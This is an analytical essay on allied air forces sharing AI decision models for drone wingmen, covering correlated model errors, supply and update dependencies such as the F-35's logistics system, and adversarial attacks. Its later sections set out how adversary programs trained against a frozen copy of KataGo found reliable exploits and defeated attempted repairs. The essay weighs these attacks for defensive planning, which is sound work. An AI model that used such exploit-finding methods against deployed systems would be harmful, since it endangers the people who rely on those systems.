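Researchers can now make much larger comparisons by putting the same questions to hundreds of AI models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models on multiple-choice questions and on matching CVs to jobs. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

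| Set of models | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models on the HELM leaderboard | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard | 42% | 13% |

The 60 per cent figure, which people often quote for all 350 models, comes from the smaller set. It describes how alike two models' errors are when both are wrong, not the chance that one errs if the other does. This similarity matters in a vote, where two identical wrong answers can outvote a right one. For 40 wingmen, how often both models are wrong matters more.

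*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 language models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160, or about 1.3 per cent, that every model got wrong. If the models had failed independently, we would expect no such questions, even if each model had got half its answers wrong. The result looks much like the Eckhardt–Lee example, with a small set of problems on which every system fails. However, some of the agreement arose because the test questions themselves were flawed. Allies that judge their models by a common test set could make the opposite mistake and take shared errors in the test for good performance.

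Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, erred more alike. On the Hugging Face set, each of these added about seven percentage points. More accurate models also erred more alike, even after allowing for company and architecture. One plausible reason is that accurate models have learned the easy cases, so their remaining errors cluster on the hard ones. An alliance that held a competition and bought the two best models might therefore get a pair whose errors are more closely correlated than those of two models chosen at random.

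Company names were also a poor guide to whether two models would make the same mistakes. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. A defence ministry that buys a second model as a backup should ask where its training data, base software and simulator came from.

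#### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. In their usual example, every employer screens job applicants with the same model, so an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere.

Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used the same model, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20 per cent got none, far fewer than with a shared model but far more than with independent rankings. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20 per cent includes correct rejections as well as shared errors.

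An intruder that every wingman fails to recognise is much like the applicant whom every firm rejects. Other conclusions from this literature carry over less well. For example, some theorists argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers get several and can choose among them, but air combat has no equivalent benefit.

Agreement between models can also mislead the people in charge. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when similar models all make the same error, their agreement looks like confirmation. If four wingmen with the same model all report a contact as hostile, the pilot has received one model's classification repeated four times. The display should probably make this obvious, for example by showing how many different models produced a classification.

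#### How far this applies to air combat

The percentages for language models don't carry over to models that fly aircraft. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, whereas a model such as Helsing's Centaur learns from experience it generates in a simulator. A wingman can also choose a bad turn in far more ways than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers, and two bad turns may have very different consequences.

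The causes of correlated errors in language models probably apply to allied air forces' models too. Developers in different countries may use the same toolkit, the same estimates of enemy radars and the same published training methods, which would make their models' errors more alike, as shared training text does for language models. Air forces would also select for accuracy, as language-model leaderboards do. I therefore expect substantial correlation between allied models, but its size has to be measured.

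The coordination experiments with levers and card games don't contradict this, because two models can learn different conventions and still fail in the same situations.

The partners could make an affordable first measurement by running two models through the same 10,000 simulated situations and counting the joint failures. If each model fails in 2 per cent of situations, they would expect about four joint failures under independence and about 101 under the Eckhardt–Lee example, a difference that would be hard to mistake. They should also identify the situations in which both models failed, because those are the ones to train on next.

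Simulator testing becomes impractical for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming that such systems fail independently. If two models each failed once in 10,000 situations and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million, and the partners would need several hundred million runs to check this. At any level of reliability, a simulator also can't reveal failures caused by its own mistaken assumptions.

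### When one shared model is safer

The calculations so far use the same error rate for every model. This understates the benefit of sharing, because a model that five countries test and correct together should make fewer errors than one that a single country maintains. Each partner tests the model in different conditions, such as Arctic weather, crowded European airspace or long flights over the Pacific, and all partners receive every correction.

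Suppose five allies have eight wingmen each and use separate national models that follow the Eckhardt–Lee example. Each aircraft then fails in 1.99 per cent of situations. At least half the fleet fails when three or more of the five models fail, which happens in 1.001 per cent of situations. Nearly all of these are the 1 per cent in which every model fails.

If joint testing reduced the error rate of a single shared model to 0.5 per cent, an average of 0.2 aircraft would fail, compared with 0.8 under the five separate models. The chance of mass failure would be 0.5 per cent, half that of the separate models. The allies would be better off on both measures, even with the same software on every aircraft. The chance of mass failure is the same under both arrangements when the shared model's error rate is about 1 per cent.

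The answer is very different if the national models fail independently. With error rates of 2 per cent, three or more of the five would then fail together in only 0.008 per cent of situations. A shared model would have to be about 250 times as reliable as a national one to match that. The choice between one model and several therefore depends mainly on how many situations would cause all the national models to fail even though they are separate, and an alliance needs an estimate of this number more than it needs arguments about sovereignty and cost.

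It is also uncertain whether joint testing can halve an error rate. Littlewood and colleagues describe a law of diminishing returns in testing. Frequent faults show up early, and the rest are rarer and harder to find. In one study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults discovered were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of use. Five times as much testing will therefore remove fewer than five times as many errors. I think halving the error rate is plausible where the partners bring different experience, and much less likely where they all run the same simulated scenarios more often.

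### How many models to fly

The table below divides the 40 wingmen as evenly as possible among one, two, three or five models, each with an error rate of about 2 per cent. The last column gives the share of all pairs of aircraft that carry different models, as a rough measure of how much coordination is at risk.

| Number of models | At least half fail, if models are independent | At least half fail, if 1% of situations defeat every model | Pairs with different models |
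|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 51% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.03% | 68% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 1.001% | 82% |

Using two models instead of one raises the chance of losing at least half the fleet, because each model flies half the aircraft and either could fail. The chance of losing all 40 aircraft falls to 0.04 per cent if the models fail independently, and to about 1 per cent if the same situations are hard for both. A coalition should therefore decide how many working aircraft its mission needs before it chooses the number of models. Two may be enough if a few surviving aircraft can complete the mission.

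If some situations make every model fail, three models provide nearly all the available benefit. Going from three to five would then reduce the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, and the coalition would have to pay for two more models, test them and teach its pilots how they behave. More of its aircraft would also fly beside partners whose choices they can't predict. Five models would be easier to justify if measurements showed that their failures were close to independent.

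Cheaper software does little to change this. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing a program and that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. This might make hand-written tactics affordable for a second or third model. But versions written by the same language model may well share its errors, and every version still needs its own tests.

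An alliance can also put several models on each aircraft and have them vote. With three models on every wingman and the 1 per cent of hard situations, each aircraft would fail about 1.03 per cent of the time. The chance of mass failure would be the same as with three models spread across the fleet, but the average number of failures would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. All the aircraft would behave alike, so the coalition would keep its coordination. But voting works well only when there is one right answer. Three models can sensibly vote on whether a contact is a decoy. If one model selects a left turn, another a right turn and the third a climb, there is no majority, even though all three manoeuvres may have been good.

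Most coalitions could reasonably start with one well-tested shared model for manoeuvre and separately built models that vote on what the sensors have detected. Misidentification seems more likely than a manoeuvre error to affect the whole fleet, and voting on identification requires little coordination. If joint simulations then show that a second or third manoeuvre model succeeds in situations where the shared one fails, the coalition can assign the models by formation, so that wingmen flying close together still use the same one. A formation's pilot could lose all of its wingmen at once, but the neighbouring formation would be more likely to keep its own.

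## Finding the single points of failure in supply, data and updates

Giving neighbouring formations different models protects them from each other's errors, but it helps much less if both models reach their aircraft through the same server. A fleet can also become useless even if its models make no errors, for example if a company goes bankrupt, a laboratory stops sending threat data or a government withdraws a permission. Planners can find these dependencies more easily than correlated errors, because most appear in contracts and network diagrams before the first aircraft arrives.

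### Tracing the chain back from the aircraft

A good way to list the dependencies is to start with an armed wingman on the runway and trace everything it needs back to its source. Starting from the supplier's diagram is riskier because it will probably show the computers and leave out the legal permissions.

In rough outline, the chain for a wingman with a trained decision model begins with the supplier, which trains the model on simulator and flight data using a large computing cluster. A build server combines the trained parameters with the rest of the software into one file. The supplier signs the file with a secret key, and the aircraft loads only files with a valid signature. A distribution network carries the file to each base, where crews load it together with a mission data file from a specialised laboratory. The air force also needs a licence from the supplier and, if the supplier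 is foreign, export permission from the supplier's government.

The planner then asks three questions at each step: who can stop it, how long the fleet works without it, and what replaces it. A European air force that bought American mission autonomy might answer as follows:

| Step | Who can stop it | How long the fleet works without it | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and simulator | Supplier, or an ally that withdraws its data | Indefinitely, but nobody can retrain the model | A copy held at home |
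| Training computers | Supplier or its cloud company | The same | National or rented computers |
| Build server | Supplier | Until the software needs a correction | A second server that produces an identical file |
| Signing keys | Supplier | Until the next release, or until a signature expires | A second key that the aircraft already accept |
| Distribution network | Network operator | Days or weeks | Encrypted drives and a courier |
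| Mission data laboratory | Host government | Until the enemy changes its radars | A national laboratory |
| Licence | Supplier or a court | Until it expires | A perpetual licence |
| Export permission | Supplier's government | Until stocks of parts and data run out | A supplier in another country |

The difference between the last two columns gives the size of each problem. If the fleet can work for a time *T* without a step, and a replacement takes a longer time *R* to set up, the fleet has a gap of *R* − *T*. If the air force can wait three months for its next release and needs one month to install a new signing key, losing the old key causes no gap. If a mission data file stays useful for two months in wartime and a national laboratory takes two years to build, the gap is 22 months. The air force should therefore spend its money on the laboratory first, even though losing the keys sounds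 more alarming.

Planners should also look for names that appear at more than one step, because the eight steps are far from independent. The supplier can stop five of them, and its government could order it to stop all five at once and also withdraw the export permission. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, at least one would fail in about 8 per cent of years, but that calculation leaves out the possibility of one order stopping several steps together. A second build server at the same company protects against a fire but not against a political dispute.

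### The F-35's central logistics unit

The F-35 is the most complete precedent for shared combat software. Three US services, seven partner countries and several export customers share most of its spare parts, repair depots and training. Nearly all of them depend on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which crews use to plan missions, track each aircraft's condition and order parts.

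As Defense News described it in 2016, ALIS has three layers. Each squadron has a server, which reports to a national server called the Central Point of Entry. The national servers pass data to one global unit, the Autonomic Logistics Operating Unit. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *F-35 Sustainment* (April 2016) that all data from the US fleet passed through one Central Point of Entry and then the Operating Unit. It warned that neither had a backup and that the failure of either could take the entire fleet offline.

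Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the programme, replied that there was "absolutely" no truth in the claim that losing the connection could ground the fleet. The Pentagon told GAO that F-35s could operate for up to 30 days without the connection while maintainers kept records offline. General Ellen Pawlikowski, then head of the Air Force's Materiel Command, compared ALIS to a laptop that works without the internet but eventually has to connect to send email.

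Bogdan and GAO were partly talking about different things. An F-35 can take off without the central unit, but a squadron that can't report a used part won't automatically get another. GAO also reported that, in programme officials' view, the F-35 could not fly as often as intended unless ALIS was fully functional. A planner should therefore ask separately how long the aircraft can fly, how long they can fight well and how long they can keep up the intended number of flights.

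ALIS can also ground healthy aircraft when all its servers are running. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) reports that inaccurate or missing data sometimes led the system to ground jets that were ready to fly. A shared maintenance system for wingmen could ground healthy aircraft in several countries at once, so each air force needs someone on the base with the authority to overrule it.

In August 2023 US testers checked part of the 30-day claim. A unit maintained four F-35As for six flying days with its squadron server switched off, according to DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon's operational test office. The unit then needed three more flying days to update its records. If that time grows in proportion, a month with 20 flying days offline would require another ten to catch up. The unit knew about the test in advance, and only the unclassified server was off. Maintainers found Lockheed Martin's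 instructions for working offline useful but incomplete.

The test also removed the bottom layer, whereas GAO had worried about losing the top two. Losing the central unit should be easier for a squadron at first, because its own server keeps running, but it would affect every squadron. Operating for 30 days without the central unit seems plausible, though a six-day test with four aircraft is limited evidence for it.

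### What has changed since 2016

GAO closed its main recommendation as implemented because the programme office had drawn up a roadmap for improving ALIS, but a roadmap does not itself provide a backup. In 2016 the programme was working to buy two more central units, yet DOT&E still referred to the programme's "single" unit when it described security tests at Lockheed Martin's site in Fort Worth in 2023.

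The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The F-35 Joint Program Office had installed the first 14 sets of new hardware at squadrons by January 2022. *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that an old server could weigh more than 800 pounds, while the new equipment fits into two cases weighing about 140 pounds together. The new equipment should therefore be much easier to take on a deployment.

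The software has taken longer. In February 2024 the new computers were still running ALIS software. Two years later the US Navy ordered another $47.6 million of work on ALIS and the move to ODIN, due to finish by December 2026. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026, still described ODIN as the system replacing ALIS. GAO's status notes from 2026 are inconsistent about whether the Pentagon has renamed the system or will do so when the upgrade is complete.

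ODIN uses lighter hardware but keeps the division into squadron, national and central levels, so its users still depend on the central level. Under the plan, the US government also writes the software so that the military keeps control of the system. This reduces the American services' dependence on Lockheed Martin, but for an ally it mostly moves control from the company to the US government.

### When everyone waits for the same update

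The aircraft's own software is a separate dependency. The programme planned three test versions of a release called 30R08 but needed at least 13. The release still had not reached crews in the field more than 45 months after its first test flight. DOT&E reports that testers wrote 17 deficiency reports in the 2025 financial year, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

The problem was worse in new F-35s with upgraded computers, whose software was so unstable that the programme delivered them with some combat functions switched off. By the end of September 2025 it had delivered 158 of these jets, and none of those that went to the US services was ready for combat. This happened without any government cutting off an ally, because the jets were waiting for one development team.

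A country with its own mission autonomy would not have had to wait for that team, though it might have had its own delay. The better protection is to accept new aircraft only with a software release that already works, and to keep the older computers in production until that release is ready. The F-35 programme could not easily do this because its new weapons and sensors depended on the upgraded computers.

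### Who makes the mission data

A mission data file starts with intelligence about the enemy's radars and other emitters. The work then goes through several steps:

1. Analysts describe each radar by features that a receiver can measure, such as its frequency and the spacing of its pulses.
2. Engineers select the radars that matter in a region. A longer list would cover more threats but also give the aircraft more chances to confuse two similar signals.
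3. They convert the list into the aircraft's format and play simulated signals into real aircraft equipment in a laboratory, to check that it identifies them correctly.
4. The air force sends the approved file to its squadrons, and crews load it before a flight.

US laboratories make the mission data files for the American services. Australia, Canada and Britain share a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Jennings, in *Lockheed Martin to upgrade F-35 mission data lab*, quotes a company official who said the laboratory lets the three countries reprogramme their mission data quickly for "sovereign missions". According to Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* (2024), the laboratory became 80 Squadron in April 2024, and Canadian personnel were due to join that summer, two years before Canada expected its first F-35s.

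This arrangement gives the three countries skilled people and a say in what goes into their files. But the laboratory is on an American base, and Lockheed Martin maintains its equipment. If relations broke down, the countries would keep the people but could lose the test equipment. A laboratory at home would remove that risk, but its staff would no longer work next door to the Americans, who probably have the best intelligence on many of the radars.

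Other countries have less control. The Netherlands has walled off parts of its reprogramming work to protect national information, but the work still takes place in the United States under the US military and Lockheed Martin (Trevithick, 2026, *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*).

Israel is the only country known to have negotiated the right to install its own software on the F-35 and to operate its jets outside ALIS and ODIN. It can also carry out the heaviest level of maintenance itself, though it presumably still depends on American factories for many parts. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) puts Britain closest to Israel in access to the source code, because the British company BAE Systems wrote parts of it. Israel's case shows that an exporter can grant an exception, but other buyers should not assume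 that they could get the same terms, especially after they have signed.

### The "kill switch" and the "jailbreak"

Analysts and defence officials have said there is no evidence of a hidden remote command that would let the United States disable foreign F-35s, according to Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears*. Rumours of such a command spread in 2025 as relations between Washington and several allies worsened, and Trevithick calls them completely unsubstantiated.

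Most buyers can't inspect the source code, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that no switch exists. But there are good reasons to doubt that one does. An enemy that discovered the command could use it against American jets too, if they carried the same code, and one confirmed use would badly damage American arms exports. The United States could also make the jets much less useful by withholding support, so a buyer doesn't need to settle whether a switch exists.

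Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, reopened the argument in a February 2026 podcast. According to a machine translation, he said that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a phone means removing the manufacturer's restrictions so that it accepts other people's software. Tuinman gave no details, and Trevithick notes that he may have been speaking figuratively.

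Jailbreaking the F-35, which Tuinman says is possible, would be difficult. The aircraft has more than eight million lines of code, and *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"* (Thubron, 2026) cites Ken Munro, a security specialist, who pointed out that independent researchers can't buy an F-35 to look for weaknesses. A jailbreak would remove the need for the manufacturer to approve new software, but the Dutch would still have to write the software, produce the mission data and find the parts. The attempt might also prompt the United States to stop supplying them.

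Tuinman's better argument was that the dependence is mutual, though he overstated it when he said that the British make the engines and the Americans need them. The American company Pratt & Whitney is the prime contractor for the engine, while Rolls-Royce supplies the lift system of the F-35B, the version that can land vertically. European factories make other parts that the whole fleet needs. A complete cut-off would therefore harm the United States too, though it could replace a European supplier more easily than a single European country could replace all the American ones.

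The documented dependencies of a typical European operator are as follows:

| Dependency | Who can stop it | How long the jets work without it | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central logistics unit | US government, Lockheed Martin or an accident | About 30 days on the Pentagon's estimate | Records kept by hand |
| Mission data | US government, as host of the laboratories | They can fly, but recognise new threats less and less well | A national laboratory, which most operators lack |
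| Software updates | US government or Lockheed Martin | Indefinitely, without corrections or new weapons | National software, which only Israel is known to have the right to install |
| Spare parts | Manufacturers or US export authorities | Until local stocks run out | European production of some parts |

Parts may be the most urgent of these, because the F-35 fleet is short of them even when nobody withholds any. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time in which US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. The programme wants about $13.7 billion more than planned by 2031 to reverse the decline. Lockheed Martin found enough manufacturing capacity for 95 per cent of parts but too little for 48 parts, and a shortage of one part can ground an aircraft.

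A shared pool of parts also gives courts a way to interfere with supply, so they belong on the list of those who can stop a step. In February 2024, a Dutch appeal court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel, although the Supreme Court later returned the decision to the government. The Aviationist therefore goes too far when it says that the F-35's global pool makes it impossible for one country to restrict supplies to Israel alone.

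A remote off-switch is a much more realistic concern for uncrewed wingmen than for crewed fighters, because test ranges often require a way to end an uncrewed aircraft's flight by radio if it goes out of control. A buyer should ask who holds the codes for that function, whether it stays active in combat and whether the buyer can replace the codes without the supplier.

### When the supplier is the weak point

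A military can quickly lose a service that depends on a live connection, as Ukraine did in October 2026. Its forces fit some drones with terminals for Starshield, a military satellite network that the American company SpaceX operates. On 13 October, drones began to lose their connection above a certain speed and fall out of the sky, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. A presidential adviser put the limit at 160 kilometres per hour and said Ukraine had received no warning. The restrictions also affected interceptors that defended Ukrainian cities against Russian drones.

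Accounts differ on who ordered them. In Hindustan Times' *Musk says Trump in charge after Ukraine blames SpaceX's Starshield*, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, says the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides on any limits. President Trump denied responsibility, and CBS News reported that Musk was behind the disruption. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that both Starshield and its commercial counterpart, Starlink, were working at more than 400 kilometres per hour.

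For 11 days, a country at war could not find out whether a company or a government had restricted its drones. Planners should find out in advance who has the legal right to stop a service and who has the technical ability, because these may be different people. Paying for the service did not give Ukraine's supporters control either. Poland pays for Ukraine's Starlink subscriptions, yet the Polish foreign minister resorted to asking Musk on social media whether he was playing politics with his products.

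Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022* carries a Reuters investigation in which three people said Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without specifying any errors.

A wingman's decision model runs on board, so the aircraft would not crash if the supplier's network failed. But if the software has to contact a licence server before each flight, a network failure could ground the aircraft. Buyers should refuse such a check, or at least insist that the aircraft keep working when the server does not respond.

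Licence terms can restrict the use of a system that has no technical fault. After the October restrictions, Musk accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of commercial Starlink by using it for offensive strikes. A mission autonomy supplier could similarly limit its product to defensive missions, or change the terms when a contract is renewed, so two allies could have the same model but different rights to use it.

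A supplier may also become insolvent, especially if it is a young company that depends on investors. Suppose a supplier has a 2 per cent chance each year of failing or leaving the business. Over the 20 years that an air force might keep a wingman, it would have about a one in three chance of losing that supplier. Another company may buy the product, but the engineers who understand it may already have left, and a partner government may not trust the buyer.

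A government can also remove a supplier that is working well. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. European governments now want to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for sensitive applications, and IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026) reports that the European defence sector is worried about the consequences. If developers train a wingman's model on one of those companies' computers, a rule meant to increase independence could stop the training until they move it elsewhere.

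### One faulty file sent to everyone

A supplier can also stop a fleet by mistake while fulfilling its contract. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

CrowdStrike's analysis traced the crash to a new file that called for 21 input values when the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have accessed. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many computers crashed again each time they started and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

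The file contained data about what the program should look for, much as a mission data file does. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the program, but it sent these files to everyone at once. Some customers had stayed on an older version for safety and received the faulty file anyway. An air force that carefully tests every software release but loads new threat data the night it arrives is exposed to the same problem. Sending each file to a few aircraft first would limit the damage.

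The aircraft also need a way to recover without the network. If repairing one wingman takes an hour and a base has two technicians with the right equipment, repairing 40 will take 20 hours. Keeping a protected copy of the last working software and data on each aircraft would make recovery much faster, provided the crew can switch to it without a signature from the supplier.

### Remedies and what they cost

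The cheapest remedy is escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with an independent third party, who releases it to the customer if certain events occur. For a trained model, the deposit also has to include the parameters, the training data and settings, the simulator, and the tools that turn all this into a file the aircraft will accept.

Escrow works best against insolvency, because a court filing is a clear trigger for release. A supplier that refuses to help during a political dispute may deny that it has broken the contract, and its government may forbid the release. Buyers should therefore store the deposit in their own country and obtain the export permission for it when they sign. Their own engineers should also rebuild the software from the deposit after each major update and check that the result matches the supplier's file, because a deposit that nobody has rebuilt may well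 be incomplete.

The F-35 program's experience suggests negotiating early for technical data. GAO warned in 2014 that data a government doesn't secure at the start may be unavailable or unaffordable years later. GAO reports that F-35 maintainers still can't repair some corrosion without the contractor because they lack the technical data.

National build capacity costs more because it needs full-time software staff. Thirty engineers at, say, €150,000 a year each would cost €4.5 million annually, excluding computers. A mission data laboratory costs even more. Jennings describes a $106.94 million contract, running to December 2029, for the second phase of the joint laboratory at Eglin. If the three countries share it equally, each pays almost $36 million for that phase alone. Small countries will usually have to share such a laboratory, ideally with partners that are unlikely to be in a dispute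 with them at the same time as the United States is.

A second supplier protects a buyer against the first supplier's insolvency or bad contract terms, but only if the second supplier's software already flies on the aircraft. Competition for the US CCA programme is keeping several companies in the market for now, but all of them are American, so a single US export decision could block supply from all of them. A European buyer that fears such a decision needs a second supplier in Europe. It has to pay for two sets of tests and for enough work each year to keep the second company's engineers employed on the project. The first contract must also require the aircraft to accept the second company's signing key.

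Local stores of mission data cost little, but the data goes out of date. If the enemy changes a share *c* of its relevant radars each month, the share of entries still correct after *t* months is (1 − *c*)ᵗ. At 2 per cent a month in peacetime, 89 per cent would still be correct after half a year. At 10 per cent in wartime, only 53 per cent would be. A store therefore gives a country a few months to start making its own corrections, and it is much more useful if a few national analysts know how to edit the file.

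Most air forces could begin with the store, the escrow deposit and a perpetual licence, which together probably cost far less than a laboratory. They could then test these measures by having one squadron operate for a month without the supplier's staff, network or updates. The squadron would lose some training, and the supplier might object. But a month is long enough to show what happens when stocks run low and temporary permissions expire, which six days with four aircraft could not show.

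## Protecting a shared model from an adversary

An enemy might find situations in which a decision model reliably makes mistakes, capture or steal a copy of it, or corrupt it before it reaches the aircraft. These attacks are more worthwhile when allies share a model. If five equal-sized air forces use the same model, an enemy who defeats it has defeated all of the coalition's AI wingmen, rather than the fifth it would have defeated if each force used an unrelated model.

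Sharing a model also gives the enemy more places to look for a copy. Suppose that four partners each have a 1 per cent chance of losing the model in a given year, and a fifth, with poorer security, has a 10 per cent chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or about 14 per cent. Halving the risk at each of the first four partners would reduce this to about 12 per cent, while bringing the fifth partner's risk down to 1 per cent would reduce it to about 5 per cent. The other four may therefore protect the model better by paying to improve the fifth partner's security than by improving their own.

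### Learning where a model goes wrong

The best evidence on exploitable behaviour comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to its parameters. Its training rewarded beating KataGo, whether or not the moves were good Go.

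One adversary learned to trick the Go program KataGo into ending the game too early. After a hand-written rule stopped this, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the corrected program, and the new adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring.

This adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players, though human amateurs could beat the adversary. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Searching more positions per move helped KataGo only partly. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. A wingman that makes several decisions a second can't look ahead nearly that far. KataGo also typically estimated its chance of winning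 at above 99 per cent for most of a game that it went on to lose, so a pilot could not rely on a drop in a model's confidence as a warning.

If allies use separate models, an exact copy of an attack that beat one model would probably fail against the others, but an enemy who understands why it worked may still beat them. Without any adjustment, the adversary won only 6.1 per cent of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But a Go expert among Wang and colleagues learned the trick by studying the game records, then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. Other players later used it against ELF OpenGo and several more programs.

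### Why the repairs did not hold

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the repaired program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was more of this training, in later versions of KataGo. The second was nine rounds of attack and repair on another version, and the third was a new program built on a different type of neural network. The last column of the table gives results when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move, a very strong setting.

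| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Games lost to a retrained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions | The original adversary no longer won | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Lost a few per cent of games | 42% |
| A different type of network | Lost 2.5% of games at a weaker setting | 78% |

The result for the different network is the most worrying for allies. Tseng and colleagues had hoped the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, but they now suspect self-play training or deep learning more generally. Two countries could therefore choose different networks, train both by self-play and still end up with the same weakness.

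The experimental results were more encouraging for known attacks. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to block them. An alliance that notices an attack quickly can probably repair that weakness, and a shared model has an advantage here because one partner's loss can lead to a correction for everyone.

Work on other games fits this pattern. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Policies* that simulated robots could learn to resist one adversary and then lose to the next. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) attributes the problem to self-play, which is not guaranteed to reach an unbeatable strategy in a finite amount of training. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a newly trained adversary eventually won more than half its games against agents from every training method compared. Methods that train against a varied population of opponents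 did better than most, but none came close to an unbeatable strategy.

An enemy may also gain by limiting what a model can do. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied how self-play agents, mainly in small poker games, performed when an adversary removed some of their options at chosen moments. In one family of games, these targeted removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. The attack also worked on other agents, and further training did not restore the victims' performance. Jamming a wingman's radar just when the wingman needs it might have a similar effect, although air combat is very different from small card games.

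### What changes in air combat

Few public studies of air combat examine such attacks. Pierron and Lahire (2026) compare 22 studies in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, and their table lists none that attacks a finished model, though they were not looking for any. Most of the studies also simplify the sensors and give both sides the same aircraft, so researchers would learn little about a real wingman by attacking one of these models.

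The closest evidence comes from tests against unfamiliar opponents that weren't trying to exploit the model. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) trained an agent against one scripted opponent and tested it against eight variants from 400 random starting positions. The agent did well overall, but its performance dropped sharply against some variants. It had apparently learned to exploit a rule that kept the opponent from flying too low, which suggests that its skill depended partly on that rule. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), every simulated F-16 uses the same policies, which is convenient for training but means that a trick that works against one should work against the rest.

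An enemy air force would have a much harder task than Wang and colleagues, who could query a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, in a game where both players see the whole board. In war, the enemy may lose an aircraft in each trial, doesn't know exactly what the wingman's sensors have detected, and may face a different version of the model in the next fight.

Suppose an enemy has 100 candidate tactics. One always works, and each of the others works 20 per cent of the time by luck. If the enemy tries each tactic until it fails, ruling out the 99 bad ones takes about 124 engagements on average (99 ÷ 0.8). Few air forces could sustain that many engagements against one ally. If five allies fly the same model, the enemy needs about 25 engagements with each.

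The enemy can also prepare in peacetime by watching exercises or training against a rough imitation of the model in its own simulator. The Go expert learned mostly from game records. KataGo had been in public use for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited these weaknesses. So a long run of successful exercises is weak evidence that a wingman has no such weaknesses.

### When the enemy captures a wingman

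The surest way for an enemy to get unlimited trials is to obtain the model itself. Air forces buy drone wingmen partly because they can accept losing some, so sooner or later one will probably come down largely intact in enemy territory. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone with little visible damage.

Encryption protects the model while the computer is off, unless the key is stored with the model. But the aircraft must decrypt the model to use it, so the parameters are readable somewhere in the computer during flight. If the key exists only in memory that is erased when power is lost, the model may be safer after a crash that cuts the power than after a landing that leaves the computer running.

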